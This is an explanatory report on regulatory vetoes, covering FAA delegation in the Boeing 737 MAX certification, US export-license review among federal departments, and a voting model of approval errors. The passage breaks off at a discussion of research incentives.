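Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 two leaders of the MAX program approved a stronger version. At low speed, the new version could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, over about nine seconds, compared with up to 0.6 degrees for the original. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down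 again seconds after a pilot had corrected it. In its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

### What the FAA was told

Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about these problems. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes four main episodes.

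- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew of this, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
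- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them to the FAA.

The investigators acknowledged that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to report the 10-second test. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, likewise concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is worse for the approval system than a violation would be, because stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have exposed the problem.

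Boeing also misled the FAA about pilot training requirements, which the agency had not delegated to the company. Hours after the March 2016 redesign, Boeing asked an FAA group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of the two. The government reviewers made the wrong decision on training because Boeing controlled what they knew.

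### Which decisions the FAA handed over

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that delegating the acceptance of plans did not seem to be common FAA practice. The agency initially kept the review of system safety documents related to MCAS for itself but later delegated that too.

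By then the documents described the software poorly. Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety papers to cover low-speed MCAS. The description of MCAS was spread across several files, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The panel believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, and that their involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can verify that, but the faults were noticeable enough that Boeing's own representatives had asked about them.

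The FAA relied partly on what Boeing told it to decide which findings to keep and which to delegate. If an applicant describes a function as a small change to an old system, a busy supervisor has little reason to keep its review within the FAA. Delegating the review of MCAS looked sensible for the early version. The FAA needed to reconsider that decision when the software changed, but no one there did.

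### Pressure on the people who signed

Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to keep costs down. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Program managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The program's former head called the clock an "excitement generator" and told investigators that it also reminded staff of the schedule.

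Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures suggest that many representatives felt a conflict between working for Boeing and making decisions for the government, though they do not show that any particular signature was wrong.

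Boeing's procedures made it harder to raise concerns with the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members had to try to resolve a problem inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an accepted method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

The House investigators reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for the 787. Requiring a government signature would not have solved this problem, since those managers were government employees. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49 percent did not think the agency would address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much to industry.

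### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, which stopped MCAS from moving it. The captain logged some of the warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

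The next crew therefore did not know what had saved the previous flight. On October 29 Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to hold it up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to unwanted stabilizer movement but did not name MCAS. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

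On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

Maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. Afterward, the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the sensor, and investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented its installation. But sensor faults are ordinary in aviation, and section 25.1309 is meant to keep such faults from destroying an aircraft. The repair problem became fatal because the MAX had been wrongly approved.

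### Foreign authorities as a second veto

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country that registers an aircraft issues its airworthiness certificate, so a US type certificate does not by itself let a foreign airline fly the aircraft. That country's aviation authority normally reviews a foreign design before issuing the certificate, a process called validation. Agreements between governments shorten this review. Under the agreement between the United States and the European Union, for example, the validating authority concentrates on features that are new, unusual or subject to different rules and otherwise accepts the first authority's findings.

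Foreign validation gave little protection against the 737 MAX's flaw. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency validated the design in 2017, within weeks of the FAA's approval. A foreign reviewer who starts from American findings will tend to miss whatever the Americans missed, so the two reviews were much less independent than they appeared.

Foreign authorities were more effective after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on March 11, 2019, and Singapore, Australia and the EU followed the next day. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on March 13, and the FAA grounded the aircraft later that day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The FAA may have acted on the new evidence alone, though by then almost no other country was letting the aircraft fly.

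Each foreign order applied only to that country's airlines and airspace, so China could not have grounded Southwest's aircraft in Texas. But Boeing sells most of its airliners abroad, so bans in several large markets come close to a veto over the product. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, as NBC Bay Area reported, until the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. The European agency declined to delegate its approval of the repairs to the FAA. It carried out its own review and test flights, and kept its ban until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023.

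AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the 2019 panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation authorities. A second authority that does more of its own checking is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, but the extra checking delays manufacturers even when the design is sound.

### What Congress changed in 2020

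Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its most direct response to MCAS was to limit what the FAA may delegate. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, *Title 49, §44702*, the agency may not delegate compliance findings or safety assessments for a "critical system design feature" on large airliners until it has checked the related assumptions about human behavior. A feature is critical if its failure could have catastrophic or hazardous results, and routine tasks are exempt from the limit.

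Boeing had classified one MCAS failure as hazardous, so this rule would apparently have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption before delegating. The rule would be less useful if a manufacturer classified a dangerous failure as minor. Another provision helps here by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command.

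The act also requires the FAA to approve newly selected unit members at companies that design aircraft, so Boeing no longer has the only say over who joins. Members may speak directly to the FAA, and a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. However, Congress left the members on the company's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the chances of retaliation but had not eliminated them.

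The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit, which came out two months after the act passed. The auditors wrote that "much work remains", as quoted in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House inquiry, urged the FAA to implement the act "without delay" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

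### Who has signed for finished aircraft since 2019

The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to sign airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It did this for the MAX in November 2019, while the design was under review, and for the 787 in February 2022, after production defects that included gaps in the fuselage. Boeing kept the rest of its authorization.

| From | 737 MAX certificates | 787 certificates |
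|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2019 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
| February 15, 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| September 29, 2025 | FAA and Boeing's unit, in alternating weeks | FAA and Boeing's unit, in alternating weeks |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

FAA officials had tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had based their case for the 787 on three inspections. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died, but the accident stopped the plan.

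The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years from June 1, 2025, and in September began letting the company sign certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The agency argued that its inspectors could then spend less time on certificates and more time watching critical assembly work. In July 2026 it announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA signed, and it returned full signing authority to the company (FAA, 2026). Boeing's unit still cannot approve a new design, such as the MAX 7 or MAX 10, on its own.

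The FAA had a better basis for its decision than it had in 2023, because the same factories worked under both arrangements in alternating weeks. But the published account contains no numbers, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. A similar rate of defects at the final check is also weak evidence about whether Boeing's employees should judge a new flight-control system.

### Arguments for and against delegation

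Supporters of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. In its cover letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. One passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than 10 years. Delegation was common throughout that period, so it is at least compatible with very safe flying. The record does not show that delegation made flying safe, because better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, and airliner manufacturers learn quickly from accidents.

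The Alaska Airlines accident also suggests that a government signature is not safer in itself. FAA inspectors were signing for every new MAX when that aircraft left the factory, but they did not catch the missing bolts, which were behind an interior panel by the time anyone signed. An inspector watching the assembly line would have had a better chance of noticing, which supports the FAA's argument for moving its inspectors to earlier stages.

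The evidence against delegation is strongest for new designs. The MAX representatives had the expertise that justifies the system, and some of them noticed the right problems, but their knowledge did not reach the FAA and Boeing did not act on it adequately. Critics blame this on asking employees to police their employer. The survey results fit that view, although a company engineer with no FAA role would have had even less reason to speak up. Abolishing the representatives would therefore leave the FAA without the same information unless it also had its own specialists and early access to the design, and the manufacturer had a duty to report changes.

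The joint panel did not call for an end to delegation, writing that with adequate FAA involvement and supervision, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". It wanted the FAA to deal directly with the safety-critical parts of a project and to employ enough experienced engineers that it never had to delegate work for lack of staff. This seems the most defensible reading of the MAX case. A company employee can check a routine requirement with an established test at little risk, but a novel system whose safety depends on untested assumptions needs a reviewer from outside the company.

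Even direct FAA involvement can fail if the manufacturer is too close to the test. While recertifying the MAX, the FAA ran simulator trials to see how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. Boeing had earlier relied on an assumption about that reaction time. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the trials too.

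## Export licenses: several departments can object

An export license covers particular buyers and uses, unlike a drug approval or a type certificate, which covers a product regardless of who buys it. The US government can therefore let a company ship a machine to one factory and forbid it to ship the same machine to another. The Commerce Department signs the license, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can outvote it if a dispute reaches a high enough level.

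### Which exports need a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have mainly commercial uses but could also help someone build weapons or abuse human rights. Examples include radars, machine tools and advanced computer chips. The bureau's main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department licenses most weapons exports under a separate law.

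The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a Commerce Control List that describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics. An item's entry and destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a license, and most unlisted goods need none. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023, licensed shipments made up only 0.4 percent of US exports by value. Companies normally classify their own products, but they can ask BIS when they are unsure. Under the bureau's licensing rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, it should answer within 14 days, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average.

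Export controls apply to more than physical goods. A rule of November 16, 2026 covers certain foreign data center activities in which customers use computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS can also require a license because of who the buyer is. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that officials consider a risk to US security or foreign policy, and it had more than 2,650 entries by the end of fiscal 2023. Each entry has its own licensing policy, so the list is not an embargo, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) stresses. A committee of the same four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list unless a higher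 committee reverses the result.

BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a license for a certain item, buyer or use even if the published rules don't. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from shipping its A100 and H100 AI chips to China without a license, and it published general rules on advanced chips about six weeks later. In April 2025 it did the same with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within those rules, though the government later negotiated licenses for some chip sales to China. A company can therefore suddenly need permission to sell a product it was already selling lawfully, which rarely happens to a drug maker. The 1995 order that gives other departments a say in license applications gives them no vote on whether BIS sends a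 letter.

### Judging the buyer

The same milling machine may be harmless in a car factory and dangerous in a missile plant, so BIS reviews the parties to a sale as well as the item. It considers how reliable everyone involved is and any available intelligence about them. A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it may carry conditions, such as a ban on passing the technology to someone else.

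This approach is weak because the buyer can lie or resell the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes checks a buyer before deciding on a license, but most of its checks come after shipment. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 54 checks before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS can revoke a license without notice, but it may be unable to recover goods that have already shipped.

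### From the application to the president

Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register in December 1995, still sets the procedure for reviewing export license applications. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, although each can tell Commerce which routine types it does not want to review.

| Stage | Time allowed | Who decides | What one opposed department can do |
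|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 days | Commerce | Wait for the referral |
| State, Defense and Energy review it | 30 days | Each makes a recommendation | Recommend denial, which forces a dispute |
| Operating Committee | 14 days | The chair alone | Appeal within 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries) | 11 days | Majority vote | Appeal within 5 days |
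| Export Administration Review Board (department heads) | 11 days | Majority vote | Appeal to the president within 5 days |
| President | No limit | The president | Nothing further |

Including time for appeals, these periods total 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. But days don't count while the exporter supplies missing information, while officials check the foreign buyer or consult other governments, or during any delay the exporter accepts. The bureau's web page, *Operating Committee (OC)*, gives the chair's 14 days as an average, although the order makes them a limit.

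The Operating Committee stage is unusual because the chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, hears from the departments and then decides without a vote. The chair can approve or refuse a sale even if most of the departments disagree. In Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress made an exception that allows the committee to decide cases on a few subjects by majority vote, including cases involving the hottest parts of jet engines.

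The two higher bodies decide by vote. Each had five voting members in 1995, but one member, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999. The four remaining departments can split two to two, and the order has no rule for breaking a tie.

### When Defense objects and the others agree

Suppose an Ohio company wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to an aircraft-parts factory in Southeast Asia. Commerce sees no problem and refers the application to State, Energy and Defense on day 9. State and Energy recommend approval. Defense has intelligence that the factory's owner also supplies a missile program, so on day 39 it recommends denial. Defense must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them, or the objection will not count.

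The disagreement goes to the Operating Committee, where the company may present information in person. On day 53 the chair decides to approve the sale. Defense has until day 58 to appeal, in a letter from a Senate-confirmed official. The assistant secretaries vote three to one for approval on day 69. The Secretary of Defense must make the next appeal personally, and on day 85 the department heads also vote three to one for approval. The Secretary then has until day 90 to write to the president. If the president agrees with Defense, the company cannot ship the machine; otherwise, Commerce issues the license.

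Defense has therefore held up the sale for at least 51 days and made higher-ranking officials review it, but it could not block it alone. It would also have lost if it had missed any of the three appeal deadlines. In practice, Defense would probably drop its objection sooner in return for conditions on how the factory uses the machine.

### How often departments disagree

Few applications reach the higher levels of review. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, about 1.6 percent of the applications BIS processed, and departments appealed 45 of them to the assistant secretaries.

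Departments started some of the 614 disputes to get information rather than to block a license. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS kept reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that only a few people at Defense and Energy could open. Officials at the reviewing departments said they had at times recommended denial just to start a dispute, because everyone then receives the same information.

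Critics in Congress want the Operating Committee to vote. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reported that decisions without consensus rose 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach to Preventing PRC Access*. Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS* says he also thought the short deadlines weakened the security agencies' input. In a March 2024 debate on a bill to require majority votes on China licenses, a supporter said that more than 10 percent of the time, the chair had taken a position that only one other member supported (Congressional Record (2024)).

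These numbers show that the chair uses the power to decide alone, but not that the decisions were wrong. A department that loses can already appeal to a committee that votes. Appeals may be rare because departments accept most of the chair's decisions, or because finding a Senate-confirmed official to sign a legal argument within five days is too much trouble for an ordinary sale.

Even after a department wins a dispute, the final license may omit the conditions it won. Defense officials gave GAO seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. Defense found out only when it looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. Even if BIS was right about all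 five, Commerce, which writes the final license, was able to change the agreed conditions without telling the other departments. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult them first.

### Approvals, denials and waiting times

In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications. It approved 85 percent, denied 2 percent and returned the other 13 percent without action. It returns an application when, for example, the sale needs no license or the application has serious gaps. The low denial rate does not by itself show lax review, because companies seldom apply for a license they expect to be refused, and an approval can carry strict conditions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) reviewed how licensing officers handled applications involving China and judged their work adequate to reduce the risk of wrongful approvals.

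The bureau's current leaders disagree. In their report for fiscal 2025, they accuse the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and of granting more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List. BIS granted 16 new licenses for such companies in the last three quarters of 2025. The first number appears to cover a whole presidency and the second covers nine months, but the drop is still large. The report does not break down approvals and denials for all applications.

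| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given in the 2025 report | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

In a July letter to BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed the bureau's leadership for the increase in average processing time from 38 to 62 days. Most of that increase happened in 2024, before those leaders arrived. The committee also complained that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. That is harder to test with averages, because they include only applications BIS has finished processing.

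Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, but only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and nobody could verify them. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56 percent of companies said that licenses comparable to their pending ones used to take one to three months. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and companies with stuck applications have more reason to answer such a survey. Still, one current and two former BIS employees also described a bottleneck, telling NPR that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, was personally screening every application (WXXI News' *The White House's preferred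 economic tools are hitting snags* (2026)). Licensing officers were also told to suspend all processing for a time in early 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

If these accounts are right, Commerce, unlike the other departments, can stop a sale by leaving the application unsigned. Defense loses its say if it misses a deadline, and the order's appeals begin only after a decision. In April 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a law directing BIS to decide within 90 days (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). Since a 90-day limit already exists, the bill's requirements for reports to Congress and an outside audit may have more effect than its deadline.

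### What a refused exporter can do

When BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the company within five days of that decision. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that might lead to approval, and the name of an official to talk to. It also gives the specific reasons, as far as national security allows. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice.

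The company then has another 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau that refused the license and whose decision is final within the department. If Kessler does screen every application, he would be reconsidering a case he has already seen. An exporter whose application is delayed has no denial to appeal. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let applicants sue to enforce its processing deadlines, but the 2018 act that replaced it has no such provision.

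Companies have few grounds to challenge a license denial in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let people challenge federal decisions as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company used the second argument to challenge its placement on the Entity List. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to order its temporary removal because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had violated a clear command in the statute.

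Defenders of these limits usually argue that license decisions rest on secret intelligence and foreign policy, which judges are poorly placed to assess. But the limits also protect decisions made for bad reasons, because an exporter with evidence of political interference as strong as that in the Plan B case would have no ordinary way to present it in court.

### Arms sales and Congress

Congress can block a large arms sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval in both chambers. The executive branch must notify Congress before approving a sale above certain dollar values, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to block a sale the president wants.

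In the 1970s Congress gave itself the power to block an arms sale by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress later rewrote the arms law. In 1986 both chambers voted to stop a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override.

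Informal objections have often been more effective. By custom, the State Department shows a planned sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before it sends the formal notice, and it usually waits if one of them objects. A single senator can delay a sale for months this way, even though a majority of the Senate could not legally stop it. But the administration can ignore the custom.

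Congress mostly just receives information about dual-use licenses. BIS must give it 30 days' notice before licensing certain sensitive items for countries on the US terrorism list. Under a 2025 law, BIS also reports each year on applications involving some high-risk buyers, including the applicant's name and the outcome. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) quotes a lawyer advising companies to consider possible scrutiny from Congress before they apply. Some members want more control over AI chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill to require licenses for certain chips. The bill would also let Congress review and block those licenses, much as it can with arms.

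### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A US refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from Germany or Japan. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies addressed this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 and grew to 17 members. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries. A government that wanted to allow a sale of the most sensitive goods had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it, a stronger power than the Defense Department has under the 1995 order.

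CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so the veto worked only if governments knew about a sale and brought it to the committee. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control equipment. Toshiba Machine had described the milling machines to the Japanese government as simpler models that needed no exception, so the other members had no chance to object.

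CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. Members adopt the control lists by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and cannot stop another's sale. Members tell one another about certain refusals, and a government that approves a sale another has recently refused is expected to report it.

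Member countries can no longer veto each other's individual sales, but any of them can block new entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to block entries aimed partly at itself, and the United States and some allies have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gaps remain, especially for chipmaking equipment. The United States also requires licenses for some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for continuing to supply Huawei after such a rule had led its two main competitors to stop.

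## How extra vetoes change errors and delay

CoCom gave every member country a veto over a sale, while the higher US export committees decide by majority vote. A short calculation shows how much the choice between these rules affects wrongful approvals and refusals.

### Three reviewers and 1,000 products

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz introduced the basic model in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared an organization in which two reviewers must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the model to committees of any size. Sah and Stiglitz had investment projects in mind, but the same arithmetic also applies to drugs or aircraft.

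Each reviewer passes a safe product with probability a and an unsafe one with a lower probability, b. The reviewers judge independently, so one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all n reviewers must approve a product, a safe one passes with probability aⁿ and an unsafe one with probability bⁿ, so each added veto makes both less likely to pass.

Under majority rule with three reviewers, a safe product passes if all three approve, which has probability a³, or if exactly two do. Any of the three could be the one who objects, and each case has probability a²(1 − a), so the total probability of approval is a³ + 3a²(1 − a). For a committee of n that requires k votes, the probability is the sum of C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. Replacing a with b gives the probability for unsafe products.

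Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, and that 100 of every 1,000 products are unsafe.

| Rule | Safe products passed | Unsafe products passed | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 | Wrongful approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.8% | 243.9 | 0.8 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 48.8% | 0.9 | 48.8 |

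Majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Unanimity nearly eliminates wrongful approvals but blocks more than a quarter of the safe products. Compared with majority rule, it prevents 9.6 wrongful approvals and causes 218.7 additional wrongful refusals. Unanimity is therefore better only if a wrongful approval does more than about 23 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (218.7 ÷ 9.6). The threshold drops to about eight if the alternative is a single reviewer. Letting any one reviewer approve is better than majority rule only if a wrongful approval does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

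It is hard to say whether real products exceed a ratio of 23. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, cite one notorious example of each error. In a controversial memo, an FDA epidemiologist suggested that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 more deaths from 1999 to 2003 than similar drugs would have. For the opposite error, a critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of alprenolol, a heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that nobody had confirmed the alprenolol estimate with rigorous statistics. Taken at face value, the two estimates are of similar size, so they don't support a ratio of 23 among drugs like these. A product that could cause a much larger disaster might well exceed that ratio.

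Whether unanimity beats majority rule also depends on how many products are unsafe. If half are unsafe, unanimity is better once a wrongful approval does 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only one in 100 is unsafe, a wrongful approval must do more than 250 times as much harm. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee facing a worse set of projects should require more votes.

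Adding reviewers reduces both kinds of error under majority rule, but under unanimity it causes more safe products to be rejected. A committee of five that needs three votes to approve passes 99.1 percent of safe products and 5.8 percent of unsafe ones. If it needs all five votes, it passes only 59 percent of safe products. With enough independent reviewers, a committee comes close to perfect decisions as long as the share of votes it requires lies between b and a, here 20 and 90 percent. Unanimity requires 100 percent, so a very large committee under that rule would reject almost every product. In practice, the cost of each review limits the size of a committee long before its decisions become perfect.

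### Reviewers who share evidence

Reviewers who rely on the same company tests tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agree, three vetoes have the same effect as one.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the company's tests miss the defect in one in 10 unsafe products, so all three reviewers pass it, and the reviewers each independently pass 11 percent of the other unsafe products. Each reviewer's overall rate of passing unsafe products stays at 20 percent, but unanimity now lets through 10.1 percent of them instead of 0.8 percent, and majority rule lets through 13.1 percent. If the mistakes about safe products stay independent, unanimity still refuses as many safe products as before. A wrongful approval would then have to do about 74 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal for unanimity to be better than majority rule.

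At least 10 percent of unsafe products would get through no matter how many reviewers of the same kind were added. A reviewer with separate tests could catch some of them. The European validation of the 737 MAX started from the FAA's findings, so it could miss the same problems.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

The value of a veto also depends on what its holder wants. If the example kept two independent reviewers but gave the third seat to a rival company that always objects, nothing would be approved. If the seat went to the applicant, who always approves, the third veto would have no effect and the decision would rest with the two independent reviewers.

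| Who holds the third seat | All three must agree | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer | 72.9% of safe, 0.8% of unsafe pass | 97.2% of safe, 10.4% of unsafe pass |
| A rival that always objects | Nothing passes | 81% of safe, 4% of unsafe pass |
| The applicant, which always approves | 81% of safe, 4% of unsafe pass | 99% of safe, 36% of unsafe pass |

A rival with a veto can keep every competing product off the market. Under majority rule it does less damage, because the other two reviewers on a panel of three can outvote it if they agree. Few rivals would object to everything, but one that objects to fewer products is not much better if its objections have nothing to do with safety. If a rival joined three independent reviewers as a fourth vetoer and blocked half of the products they approved, it would stop 328 safe products and prevent 0.4 wrongful approvals per 1,000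 products.

A rival may still know the technology better than the government does. If so, its test results and arguments are useful, and independent reviewers can consider them without giving the rival a vote.

The applicant's bias does the most harm under majority rule, because its vote is guaranteed and only one of the other two has to approve. Under unanimity, its approval adds no protection but does no harm unless it takes a seat that an independent reviewer would have filled. The table leaves out one way an applicant can still be useful, which is that it may decide not to apply if it knows of a defect and expects to suffer from the resulting injuries.

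### How the power to refuse changes the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of evidence, but the applicant usually decides how much to gather, and that decision depends on who can refuse approval. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study a company that pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to approve.

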